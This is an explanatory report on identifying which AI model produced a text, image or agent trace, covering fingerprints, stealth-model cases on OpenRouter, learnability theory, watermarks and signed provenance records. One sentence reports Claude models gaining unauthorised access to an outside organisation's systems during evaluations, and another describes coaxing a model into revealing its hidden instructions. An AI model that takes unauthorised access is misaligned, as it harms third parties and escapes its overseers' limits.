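# Attributing AI outputs to their source model when the true source may be unknown

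## What attribution asks and how a source can be unknown

Attributing an AI output means naming the model, model family or developer that produced a text, an image, a recording or the traces of a software agent. A model family consists of models that share a developer and a design line, or that derive from the same base model. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) give academic misconduct, cyberattacks and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) as reasons to identify the source.

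Investigators usually attribute an output by comparison. They draw up a candidate list of models they could name as the source and build a reference library of outputs or measurements from those models. They then attribute each new output to the candidate it most resembles, but the true source may be missing from the library.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, show what happens when the true source is not among a classifier's candidates. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each of five chat models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek), and it identified the right model for 97.1% of new responses, compared with 20% for guessing. They then added a sixth model, Phi-4, and trained six more classifiers, each time leaving out one model and testing the classifier on that model's responses. The classifier trained without Grok labelled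 82.8% of Grok's responses as ChatGPT. Sun and colleagues left models out to measure which ones resemble one another, but an investigator who had never heard of Grok would have seen most of the responses attributed to ChatGPT and had little reason to doubt the result.

### Four questions

Detection means deciding whether an AI made the output at all. It relies on cues that generated images share and real ones lack, whereas attribution needs traces that stay stable within one generator and differ between generators (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026, *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*). Success at detection therefore does not carry over to attribution. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave single texts to leading language models, with no list of candidates. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of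 the wholly AI-written texts as such. When asked to name the laboratory, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for at most 35% of texts from the other eight laboratories.

Verification tests whether one particular model, X, produced an output. The question comes up when a service advertises a model by name and a customer suspects a cheaper substitute. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, built such a test for coding agents. (A harness is the software that gives a model tools and runs it as an agent.) Their test has three possible verdicts: the behaviour supports the claim, contradicts it by matching another model in the library, or matches nothing in the library well enough. A plain "no" rules out only X, so the source could still be any other model, including one outside the library.

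Closed-set attribution assumes that the source is on the candidate list and always names one candidate. The arithmetic leaves no alternative. The method computes a score s(m) for the output against each model m in the library and returns the model with the highest score, and a finite list of numbers always has a highest one. The percentage that often accompanies the answer is less reassuring than it looks. Many classifiers convert scores into percentages with the softmax formula,

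p(m) = exp(s(m)) / Σ exp(s(k)), with the sum running over all candidates k,

which makes the candidates' shares add up to 1 and depends only on the differences between their scores. Suppose there are five candidates, one scoring −2 and the other four −7. The leader gets 97%. Now suppose the output resembles none of them, so that the leader scores −50 and the others −55. The leader still gets 97%.

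Open-set attribution may also answer "none of these". This answer is called rejection, and it requires a rule for how poor the best match may be before the method declines to name a source. *Proto-LeakNet* (Giusti, Guarnera and Battiato, 2026), a study of synthetic faces, defines closed-set attribution and rejection as separate tasks, noting that the literature often conflates them. Its rejection task sorts images into "known" and "unknown" without trying to identify which unknown generator produced them.

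Tracing an output back to the training data that shaped it is a different question altogether.

### Two meanings of "open-set"

Research papers use "open-set" in different senses. Giusti and colleagues use it for rejecting unknown sources. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) uses it mainly for a mode in which anyone can add a new model without retraining the tool. In this mode, the tool sends eight questions to an application, converts the replies into a list of numbers that serves as a signature, and finds the nearest signature in a database. Adding a model only requires storing its signature. But the tool returns the nearest entry however far away it is, so in the terms above this is closed-set attribution with a list that is easy to extend.

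Two results from the LLMmap experiments are easy to confuse for this reason. The tool identified the right model about 81% of the time when that model was not used in training but had a signature in the database. A separate add-on classifier, which decides whether a model has any entry in the database, was right a little over 82% of the time, and only this result is relevant to the answer "none of these".

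Livne and colleagues test their image classifier separately on rejecting unseen generators and on enrolling them from new examples. *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) uses unlabelled images from the wild to make attribution more robust to unseen generators, but has no explicit rejection step. A method may be unable to decline to name a source even if its paper's title includes "open-set" or "unknown".

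### Fingerprints and watermarks

Attribution by comparison works because models leave fingerprints, which are unintended regularities in their outputs or behaviour. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) used the term for the vocabulary and syntax typical of a model family, and found some evidence that further training can alter these fingerprints.

Differences in training data explain much of the effect, but not all of it. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, removed the possible causes one at a time. A classifier first identified which of six public models, similar in size but from different developers, had written a text 85.0% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. They then trained three models of different sizes on identical data, and accuracy fell to 55.6%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Finally, they kept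 the data, size and training settings fixed and changed only the random seed, which determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. The classifier still reached 46.1%.

Their explanation is that training can end in many different places that fit the data about equally well. Early steps influence later ones, small differences pile up, and each finished model has slightly different odds of choosing one word over another. Commercial chat models differ in much more than their random seed. Sun and colleagues still identified the source 88.9% of the time after shuffling the words in a response, because the choice of words was enough to tell the models apart. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". The traces in images can be invisible, and Livne and colleagues compare them to the noise pattern that forensic examiners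 use to recognise a particular camera's sensor.

A watermark, by contrast, is a hidden signal that a developer deliberately puts into outputs. One common design uses a secret key to bias the choice of words, so that anyone with the key can test for the bias. This difference matters when the source may be unknown, because a fingerprint is useful only to someone who already has outputs from the same model or a close relative. A watermark test needs the key but no reference outputs, so in principle it could recognise a model that outsiders have never seen, if its developer had watermarked its outputs. However, Livne and colleagues note that most images in circulation carry no watermark.

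Some researchers also use "fingerprint" for a secret response that they train into a model so that its owner can recognise it later. Because this response is planted deliberately, it belongs with watermarks. Suzuki and colleagues write "natural fingerprints" to avoid the confusion.

### What an investigator may hold

Sometimes investigators have only the output, such as an anonymous essay or an image on a social network. They cannot choose the prompt or ask for another sample, and the sample may be short. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* used texts of roughly 300 to 500 words and warns that shorter ones may not carry enough signal.

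With live access, the system is still running and the investigator can interact with it, so they can pick questions on which models are known to differ and repeat them. Access can also be partial. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) considers a website visited by an AI agent. The site cannot query the model behind the agent, but it can present multiple-choice questions in place of a CAPTCHA and infer the model from the options the agent selects. The term "black-box" is used for both this category and the previous one, so two "black-box" results may depend on very different access. Livne and colleagues, working on images, use it to mean having only the output, while Wang and colleagues apply it to methods that send queries to a running system.

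The third category is records (logs, transcripts and account data), which can identify the source model without any fingerprint. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that it had reviewed its own test transcripts and found three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. Anthropic knew which models it had been running, but someone with only the traces on an affected server would have had to infer this. A customer's records are weaker evidence of the source model, since a log of what a coding agent did on the customer's machine does not show which model the remote service was running.

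### How a source can be unknown

A model is known if it has an entry in the reference library, and any source without an entry is unknown, however famous it is. The phrase "none of the known models" therefore covers different kinds of cases, and it fits some better than others.

"Unknown" is the correct answer when the source model was released after the investigator built the library. New models are released often. Desai and colleagues tested 72 models from 13 laboratories, all released between July 2024 and November 2026, and those were only a selection of leading ones. Pasquini and colleagues expected the problem to arise "only in a short window right after a public release", until someone adds the new model to the library. That is reasonable for prominent public models but less plausible for models on open sharing platforms, which according to Livne and colleagues already host hundreds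 of thousands of versions and gain more every day.

And it fails entirely for models that a company uses only internally. For their outputs, "none of the known models" is again the correct answer, and no later release will change that. Such outputs do reach the public. Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, discusses two attacks on cryptographic schemes that Anthropic published in July 2026, both produced by a Claude model it had not yet released. In December the company published a paper and a computer-checked proof on the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in mathematics. It credited an internal research model, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). In both cases outsiders know the source because Anthropic named it, and they could not have queried the model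 to check.

The unknown source may also be a human. "None of the known models" is true of a person, but most readers will take it to mean an uncatalogued AI. Human writing can also be wrongly attributed to a known model. *Beyond Via* (2026), a study of language models' influence on academic papers, tested a classifier with six categories for models and one for humans, and found it fairly common for human writing to be classified as a model's. A classifier with no human category has to attribute all human writing to a model. Attribution therefore has to start by testing whether an AI wrote the text, and the finding should include the result of that test.

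The answer "none of the known models" is ambiguous when the source is a private fine-tune. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of data, and anyone who has the model's weights can do it privately. Pasquini and colleagues examined five fine-tunes of Meta's Llama 3.1. One that had been changed only to remove its refusals kept a signature close to the original's. A medical version had moved furthest away, and when asked who made it, it named OpenAI. That version is public, but a hospital could make a similar one and keep it private. "None of the known models" would then be correct about the exact model but misleading about its descent from Llama. Often a classifier won't give this answer at all. Livne and colleagues found that theirs was worst at recognizing a source as unknown when it was a fine-tune, which it confidently assigned to a known sibling.

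Distillation raises a similar problem, because a model distilled from another company's model may pick up its habits. In Desai and colleagues' study, the detectors usually attributed texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. The researchers suggest distillation as a possible reason.

A catalogued model can also look unfamiliar because someone has changed how it is set up. Randomness settings seem to matter little on their own; Sun and colleagues could identify which of five temperatures a model was using only 37.9% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Standing instructions from the application's developer, or a system that feeds the model retrieved documents, can change its answers much more. Whether the result counts as unknown depends on what the method was built to recognise. LLMmap is designed to identify the model despite such changes. *FLIPS* (2026) is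 designed to tell apart instances of the same language model, and its detector for unseen cases flags unseen instances, so a source it labels "unknown" may be a model already in the library.

Mixtures are the most awkward case. A service can route successive requests within one job to different models, as Wang and colleagues point out, so no single model produced the whole trace. The same problem arises in text when one model drafts and another rewrites, or when a person edits the result. The mixture may match no entry in the library even if every contributor is there, in which case "none of the known models" is correct for the mixture even though each part has a known source.

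How different a model must be to count as a new source is partly a matter of convention. In *Progressive Open Space Expansion for Open-Set Model Attribution*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) included 53 unknown image generators in their benchmark, ten of which differed from a known one only in the random seed. An investigator who wants to know which company is responsible would hardly call those ten unknown. Wang and colleagues warn that a claim may concern a model family, a single version, a running service or the handling of one request, and that evidence at one level does not prove claims at the others. Their own "unknown" verdict means only that the evidence does not sufficiently support any model in the library, and it does not identify what was actually running.

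## Drawing up the list of candidate models

An investigator chooses the candidate models before measuring anything, and if the true source is not among them, more careful measurement cannot identify it. A method that can reject every candidate may avoid naming the wrong model, but rejecting them all does not show which models to add.

In 2026 several companies publicly tested unreleased models under code names. Outsiders guessed who had made these "stealth models", and within about a week the developers identified themselves.

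### Hunter Alpha

On 11 March 2026 a free model named Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a platform that routes users' requests to many companies' models. The listing named no developer. A week later, Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (2026) described the speculation about who had made it, much of which centred on the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to Chinese media, DeepSeek's next model, V4, was due as early as April.

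When Reuters tested the model, it described itself as a Chinese model trained mainly in Chinese, with training data up to May 2025. DeepSeek's chatbot gave the same cutoff. The model would not name its developer. Its listing advertised a trillion parameters and a million-token context window, which resembled the rumours about V4. Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, thought the strongest signal was the model's reasoning style, which he said is hard to disguise and tends to reflect training.

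Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, disagreed. He thought Hunter Alpha was probably not V4, because it handled tokens differently from DeepSeek's existing systems and had different architectural patterns. The small blog Intelligibberish had also asked another Chinese company, Zhipu, for comment. Its post *Hunter and Healer Alpha* (2026) predicted that the link to DeepSeek would be confirmed if Hunter Alpha vanished before V4 came out and V4 had similar characteristics.

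On 18 March Xiaomi, a maker of smartphones and electric cars, announced that Hunter Alpha was an "early internal test build" of its model MiMo-V2-Pro. The head of Xiaomi's model team, Luo Fuli, had worked at DeepSeek, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*.

DeepSeek V4 was the leading candidate for the model behind Hunter Alpha, but DeepSeek had not released it, so outsiders had none of its outputs. They could only compare Hunter Alpha with older DeepSeek models and with rumours about V4.

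The clues fit DeepSeek, but a clue favours one candidate over another only if the first would be more likely to produce it. Any Chinese company's model might describe itself as Chinese, and two companies can easily stop collecting training data in the same month. Similar reasoning could come from similar training methods, which researchers may take with them when they change employers.

Leaving a developer off the list can change the conclusion drawn from the same evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the clues had a 30% chance of appearing together if the developer was DeepSeek, 10% if it was Zhipu and 30% if it was Xiaomi. An investigator who considers only DeepSeek and Zhipu, and starts with no preference, ends up 75% confident in DeepSeek. Adding Xiaomi, again with no preference, lowers this to 43%, the same as for Xiaomi. Leaving a candidate out amounts to giving it a starting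 probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. The investigator could add an entry for "some other developer", but would then have to estimate how likely the clues are from a model that nobody has examined.

Some people may have suspected Xiaomi before the announcement, but Reuters' story did not mention it. Ozkul reached the right conclusion without naming Xiaomi, because evidence against one candidate does not require a complete list of candidates. The evidence was still uncertain, since DeepSeek could have changed its tokenizer or architecture for V4.

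### Pony Alpha and Ox Alpha

Earlier cases can suggest which developers' models to put on the list. In February 2026, an anonymous model called Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, and five days later Zhipu confirmed that it was part of its GLM-5 system. When another anonymous model, Ox Alpha, appeared on 20 August, Zhipu (by then Z.ai) was an obvious candidate. It had released GLM-5.3 only six days earlier.

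Outsiders also had better measurements this time. *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (Riley, 2026) describes modelprint, a tool written by a developer who uses the name unclecode. It sends nine probes to an anonymous service and compares the responses with those of known models. Four of the probes concern the tokenizer, which cuts text into the fragments, or tokens, that a model reads. Services report how many tokens a prompt used, so two models with the same tokenizer should give matching counts for the same prompt, after adjusting for any text the service adds. Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on six of the nine probes, including all four token counts. No other laboratory's best candidate matched more than two of the four.

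Ox Alpha's own statements did not help identify it. DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM* reports that the agency got the model to reveal its standing instructions by asking how many words the previous message contained. Those instructions were to identify itself only as "ox-alpha", from an undisclosed organisation. Hunter Alpha may have had similar instructions, since it told Reuters that it knew only its name, size and context length.

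Even so, opinion moved away from the right answer. Some testers favoured Xiaomi. Others thought the token counts matched cl100k_base, an OpenAI tokenizer, and took this as evidence against a Chinese developer. But OpenAI has published the tokenizer, so any company can use it or build on it. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* (2026) reported that speculation had shifted to Microsoft's forthcoming MAI 2.

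The newsletter also suggested considering DeepSeek because, it said, V4 had made a similar debut under the name Hunter Alpha. But Xiaomi had claimed Hunter Alpha five months earlier, so a mistaken attribution was still influencing the candidate list for another model after it had been corrected.

Z.ai revealed on 26 August that it had made Ox Alpha, when it released GLM-5.3-Flash and described it in *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash* as "Previously previewed as Ox Alpha". Claims of authorship need checking, especially when a popular model has no acknowledged owner. The security company Netcraft reported on impersonators who exploited the name in *Nobody Claimed Ox Alpha, So Its Impersonators Went Unchallenged*. Z.ai also published the model's weights, as TechNode reported in *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026), so anyone who had saved Ox Alpha's replies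 could compare them with the released model's.

### Developer, family or exact version

Whether these models counted as unknown depends on how precisely the investigator wanted to name them.

| Code name | Developer | Family | Exact version | Days from appearance to confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha | Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM | GLM-5 | 5 |
| Hunter Alpha | Xiaomi | MiMo | Early test build of MiMo-V2-Pro | 7 |
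| Ox Alpha | Z.ai | GLM | GLM-5.3-Flash | 6 |

In all three cases, "none of the known models" was the correct answer for the exact version, because the developers had not yet released the models. For Ox Alpha, "Z.ai" and "the GLM family" were also correct, and a library containing GLM-5.3 could support both answers. "GLM-5.3" was wrong because Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters rather than 743 billion and also accepts images and video. Unclecode had warned that "Matching fingerprints prove shared infrastructure, not identity", because a laboratory can run two different models on the same systems. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter correctly suggested that Ox Alpha might be an unreleased variant, because GLM-5.3 had no public vision features.

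Attributing outputs to developers rather than individual models leaves fewer sources unknown, since one catalogued model is enough to make its developer known. But the investigator must assume that a new model will resemble its developer's older ones in whatever the method measures. Token counts can stay the same across a family if the developer keeps the tokenizer, while further training may change the choice of words. Architecture can also mislead, since a model may resemble other developers' models in parts of its design. In *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, Raschka finds that the model combines a scaled-down version of part of GLM-5.2's design with attention layers in the style of Moonshot's Kimi Linear and a component in the style of DeepSeek V4.

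One product name can cover several versions of a model. Xiaomi described Hunter Alpha as an early build of MiMo-V2-Pro, so a library that later added the finished model might still lack the version people used in March.

Sometimes it is unclear which company counts as a model's developer. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, made its model Tenet by fine-tuning Moonshot's Kimi K3. Attributing a Tenet output to Moonshot identifies the developer of the base model but not the company that adapted it. An investigator who wants to know whom to hold responsible needs to decide in advance which of the two counts as the answer. Otherwise, they may be tempted to choose whichever one best fits the results.

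### What a sample of outputs can prove

The stealth models were hard to identify partly because the lists of candidates were incomplete. Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024), in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, argue that attribution also has a mathematical limit. They treat everything a model can write as a formal language, which is a set of strings. Attribution then means working out which set a sample came from.

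Suppose model A can write only "red", "green" and "blue", and model B only "red", "green" and "gold". If an investigator sees "red, green, red", either model could have written it, and a million more repetitions of the two shared words would not rule out either one. A single "blue" would rule out B and leave A.

That conclusion depends on the list being complete. If an unlisted model C can write all four words, "blue" could have come from A or C, and no sample of A's outputs can rule out C. The investigator can prove that the source is neither A nor B only if it writes both "blue" and "gold", or a word that neither A nor B can write.

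The theory of such problems goes back to the computer scientist E. Mark Gold. In his 1967 definition, a learner sees strings from an unknown language one at a time and guesses the language after each. The strings can come in any order, as long as every string in the language eventually appears. The learner succeeds if its guesses eventually become correct and stay correct. A class of languages is "identifiable in the limit" if a single learner succeeds on every language in the class. The learner doesn't have to detect when its guess is right, so an investigator can't conclude from identifiability in the limit that a particular finite sample is enough.

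Gold showed that some infinite classes of languages are not identifiable. Let L₁ contain only "x", L₂ contain "x" and "xx", and so on, and let L∞ contain every string of x's. If the longest string so far has five x's, the source could be L₅ or L∞. A learner that always guesses the smallest language that fits will keep changing its guess if the source is L∞, while one that eventually settles on L∞ can be wrong because the source might be a finite language whose longest string has already appeared.

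Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that identification is possible exactly when every language in the class has a "tell-tale" and there is a procedure for listing the tell-tales. A tell-tale is a finite set of a language's strings that are not all in any smaller language in the class that the language contains. In the colour example, "blue" and "gold" together are a tell-tale for C, because neither A nor B contains both. L∞ has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its strings is also contained in some Lₖ.

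A finite list of distinct languages is identifiable because it always has tell-tales, as long as a program can check which strings belong to each language. An infinite list may or may not be identifiable. If model number k could write only a string of exactly k x's, one output would identify the source even among infinitely many models. The problem in Gold's example comes from the way its languages nest inside one another.

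Cebrian and colleagues argue that fine-tuning creates this kind of nesting, because someone could fine-tune a base model on any finite set of strings and get a model that writes exactly those strings. Real fine-tuning rarely does this, because language models normally give every possible next word some probability, however small, unless the service cuts off the unlikely ones. A fine-tuned model and its base can therefore usually write the same strings and differ only in how often they write them. In a footnote, they relax the assumption to a model that can write *at least* the chosen strings, but Gold's argument also requires that the model be unable to write some string that the model with the larger set of possible outputs can write.

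If every model can write every string, no output is impossible for all the known models. A method that considers only what a model *can* write could therefore never justify the answer "none of these". Gold's definition does not cover a source missing from the list, because it assumes that the true language belongs to the class. The positive result for finite lists depends on the same assumption.

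### What probabilities add

Cebrian and colleagues also prove that a learner in Gold's framework may be unable to distinguish even two models. In their example, both models can write every string of x's, but the first writes an even number of x's half the time and the second a sixth of the time. An adversary may present the strings in order of length, once each. Either model could have produced this sequence, so the learner cannot tell which one did.

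The proof depends on the investigator not knowing how often each model writes each string. If the investigator instead sees independent random outputs, the two models are easy to separate. An even-length string is three times as likely from the first model as from the second, and an odd-length string is only three fifths as likely. If 10 of 20 outputs have even length, the evidence favours the first model by (3 × 3/5)¹⁰, or about 357 to 1. Choosing the first model whenever at least 7 of 20 outputs have even length gives the wrong answer about 6% of the time when the first model is the source and 4% when the second is.

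Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling could reveal such differences. In their summary, they nevertheless call attribution in realistic settings "provably impossible, even with unlimited data", a stronger claim than their theorem supports. They also describe their setting as the most favourable for the defender, but it hides the frequencies, which are the most useful evidence. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier that could usually identify the right chat model from a single response, and it would hardly have worked if frequencies carried no information.

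In a real investigation, the adversary may be someone running a disinformation campaign, who can generate thousands of texts and publish only those that look like another model's work. The published texts are then not a random sample of the source model's output, and calculations that assume they are can be badly wrong.

More data does not solve the problem of a missing source either. Suppose a third model, unknown to the investigator, writes even-length strings 40% of the time. A typical sample of 100 of its outputs has 40 strings of even length and 60 of odd length. Comparing only the two listed models gives odds of about 590,000 to 1 in favour of the first, although neither produced the sample. More outputs would increase those odds further.

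The investigator can notice the mistake by checking how well the first model fits, rather than whether it fits better than the second. That model should produce about 50 even lengths in 100 outputs, give or take 5, so 40 is suspicious but not conclusive. In 1,000 outputs it should produce about 500, give or take 16, so 400 would be very hard to explain. The investigator can therefore use probabilities to reject every listed model, if the sample is large and representative enough.

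An investigator cannot tell from outputs alone which of two companies produced them if both run the same weights in the same way. For models that differ only slightly, the number of outputs needed to tell them apart grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference requires about four times as many outputs. A model's probabilities also depend on the prompt, which an investigator with only the output usually does not know, and a user can ask one model to imitate another.

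### How many candidates there are

To estimate how many models an investigator might have to consider, Cebrian and colleagues used Ecosystem Graphs, a Stanford catalogue that listed 359 models and 112 datasets in January 2025. They counted every closed model once. For every open model they counted the original plus one possible fine-tune on each dataset:

N = C + O × (1 + D),

where C is the number of closed models, O the number of open models and D the number of datasets. N rose from around ten in 2019 to more than 30,000 by 2025, doubling about every six months. Allowing fine-tunes on two datasets at once raised the total to about a million, with a doubling time of a little over four months.

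Nearly all of these are models that someone could make, and the researchers did not check how many exist. The formula also leaves out private datasets and different training settings, so it does not give an upper limit. The number of model versions already on open sharing platforms is better evidence that no one can compile a complete list.

For a single text, computing power is a smaller obstacle than the conclusion of Cebrian and colleagues' paper suggests. They estimate that calculating how likely a text of 100,000 tokens is under every model in the catalogue would take the Frontier supercomputer about 1.3 seconds, under optimistic assumptions. Doing the same for 30,000 variants of similar average size would take about two minutes. Their figure of 200 years is for checking everything Americans generate with AI in a year, which an investigator with one suspicious text doesn't need to do.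 But the calculation requires access to the models, which more computing power can't provide for a private fine-tune or an unreleased system.

### Recording the list

No list is complete, so the finding should include enough detail for a reader to judge what is missing. It should give the date of the list, because a new model can make the list out of date within days. GLM-5.3, for example, was six days old when Ox Alpha appeared. If the investigator collected reference outputs on a different date, the finding should give that date too, since a service can change the model behind an unchanged name.

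In the finding, the investigator should also explain how they chose the candidates and what the list covers. "All major models" is too vague to check. A useful description gives the developers and versions, the languages and types of output, the level at which the method is meant to identify a source, and whether the list includes fine-tunes and recent anonymous previews. Adding candidates also changes how well a method rejects unknown sources, so a longer list is not always better.

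Models that the investigator could name but not sample need their own entry, with the reason they could not be sampled. Some are unreleased, and others are available only to selected customers. Tenet, for example, had no public interface or weights when Harvey announced it as a research preview. For Hunter Alpha, a careful record from 17 March 2026 would have listed the available DeepSeek and GLM models as sampled, and DeepSeek V4 as suspected but unavailable. It would also have shown whether anyone had tested Xiaomi's existing models. Readers could then have seen that the case for V4 included no direct comparison with it.

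The investigator should keep the disputed output and the original measurements, and repeat the comparison when a missing candidate becomes available. If the answer changes, the investigator should send the correction everywhere the first finding went.

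## Checking watermarks, metadata and developers' records

Before comparing an output with known models, an investigator should look for a watermark, a signed record in the file or an entry in a developer's logs. Any of these can point to a developer without the need for reference outputs. Finding none is much less informative, because many sources leave no traces and ordinary handling can destroy the traces that others leave.

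### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A text watermark uses a secret key to influence the pick.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models*, by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, describes a design in which the software uses the key to choose a random set of "green" tokens before generating each token, and makes them slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the sets and count the green tokens in a text. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, give or take 7. About 3 in 1,000 unmarked texts of that length would contain 120 or more.

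This design slightly changes the model's probabilities, but other designs leave them unchanged and use the key only to make the random pick. *TextSeal2* (2026) describes one of these, Gumbel-max, by Aaronson and Kirchner. The software combines the key with the last few tokens to give each candidate token a number R between 0 and 1. These numbers look random, but anyone with the key can recalculate them. The software then picks the token with the largest value of R^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token.

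Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 60% and "large" 40%, and the key gives them R values of 0.3 and 0.8. The result for "big" is 0.3^(1/0.6), or about 0.13. The result for "large" is 0.8^(1/0.4), or about 0.57, so the software writes "large". The R values change with the preceding words, and over many such choices the software would still choose "big" 60% of the time. But the chosen tokens tend to have high R values, which a detector can look for.

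To test a text of n tokens, the detector recalculates R for each token and adds up the scores:

S = Σ −ln(1 − Rᵢ), with the sum running over the n tokens.

In unmarked text, each score averages 1, and S follows a gamma distribution with mean n and standard deviation √n. For example, five tokens with R values of 0.80, 0.95, 0.60, 0.99 and 0.70 have scores that add up to about 11.3, compared with an expected 5. Five unmarked tokens would reach that total about 1.2% of the time.

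Real text usually gives a weaker signal per token. When the next token is almost certain, the software picks it whatever its R value, so its score averages about 1 even in marked text. Suppose the scores in a marked text average 1.2. Over 50 tokens the expected total is 60, but a detector with a 1% false-positive rate has a threshold of 68, so it would miss most marked texts of this length. Over 400 tokens the expected total is 480 and the threshold is about 448, so the detector would catch most of them.

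The companies' own watermarks work similarly. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini and which Anthropic used as the basis for Claude's watermark. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and gives each a value derived from the key. It then compares the candidates in a knockout tournament, in which the higher value advances. If every candidate is the same token, the tournament has no effect. The detector averages the values over the whole text.

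OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, uses the key to choose among several adjusted sets of probabilities that average out to the original ones. The model then makes a fresh random choice from that set. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), an "entropy budget" limits how strongly the key can affect the choice. This preserves more variety between answers to the same prompt but makes the watermark harder to detect.

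Each of these tests is a form of verification because it checks a text against one particular key. Its false-positive rate depends on how unmarked text scores. The test would also work on an unreleased model's outputs if the developer had used the same key. A positive result usually identifies the developer rather than the model, because the published version of SynthID-Text carries no message beyond the watermark itself. A developer could encode a version number or use a separate key for each model, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

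Testing for many developers' watermarks increases the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests, each with a 1% false-positive rate, an unmarked text has a 9.6% chance of triggering at least one.

### How often detectors find the mark

OpenAI published test results for its text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). At a 1% false-positive rate, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. Detection fell to 17% after 25% of the words were changed. OpenAI also tested the 24 official EU languages with translations of the same 500 prompts, and detection ranged from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish. The company could raise the lower rates by strengthening the watermark.

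Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. At the same false-positive rate, they detected 39% of 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. This does not show that textGrain is better, because the models and texts were different and the researchers used a simple average of the token values instead of the trained detector that Google's software also includes. The results also do not show how well Anthropic's detector works, because the company has not disclosed its settings.

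Code is much harder to watermark than prose because it leaves the model fewer choices. In the same study, the detector's AUROC on code was 0.55 for one model and 0.57 for the other. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen watermarked sample scores higher than an unwatermarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers generated each program with and without the watermark from the same random seed, and between 25% and 31% of the pairs were identical character for character, which left no watermark to detect.

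### Reading a watermark in an image or recording

Google's SynthID also marks images, audio and video. For images, one neural network makes small changes to the pixels of a finished picture. A second network is trained together with the first to detect those changes, even after compression or cropping. To read the mark, a checker runs the second network on the file and compares the network's score with a threshold. The checker does not need the original picture, the prompt or other images from the same model.

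A watermark check's result may apply to only part of a file. The Gemini app scans the audio and visuals of an uploaded video separately. In a sample answer from Google, the app finds a watermark in ten seconds of the audio and none in the visuals. That would be evidence that Google's AI produced or altered some of the audio, but the source of the visuals would still be unknown.

A SynthID mark may come from a company other than Google. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026 and also uses it for audio, so the investigator needs to know whose marks a checker recognises. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the documentation for its checking service, advises users to look at a file's signed record before attributing an image to a provider. The service's watermark result has a field for the model's name, but it can be empty.

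### How a signed record binds a file to its maker

The signed records follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and companies usually call them Content Credentials. Software that creates an image writes a "manifest", which can record that an AI model made the image, which model it was and when. The software adds a hash of the image data to the manifest. This is a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. The software then signs the manifest with the developer's private key and attaches a certificate that names the key's owner.

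A checker recalculates the image's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest, which shows whether the image has changed. It then uses the public key in the certificate to test the signature, which shows whether the manifest has changed. Last, it checks whether the certificate's issuer is on a list of trusted issuers. Without this step, the signature would show only that someone holding the matching private key had signed the manifest.

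OpenAI's service reports the outcome as "trusted", "valid", "invalid" or "not_present". Under the C2PA standard, a valid manifest is intact and correctly signed, and a trusted one also has a certificate from a recognised issuer. The service counts either as a detection if the manifest names OpenAI as the issuer and records that AI generated the content. The investigator should note whether the manifest was trusted or only valid, because one that is only valid is weaker evidence of who signed it.

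A signed record, or manifest, can be far more specific than a watermark. In a sample result in OpenAI's documentation, the manifest gives the company's legal name, the model "gpt-image" and the time of creation to the second, while the SynthID check on the same file finds nothing. But a manifest is easy to lose. A screenshot copies only the picture and shows no sign that the original file had one. OpenAI uses both methods on images so that one may survive when the other does not.

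### What a positive result supports

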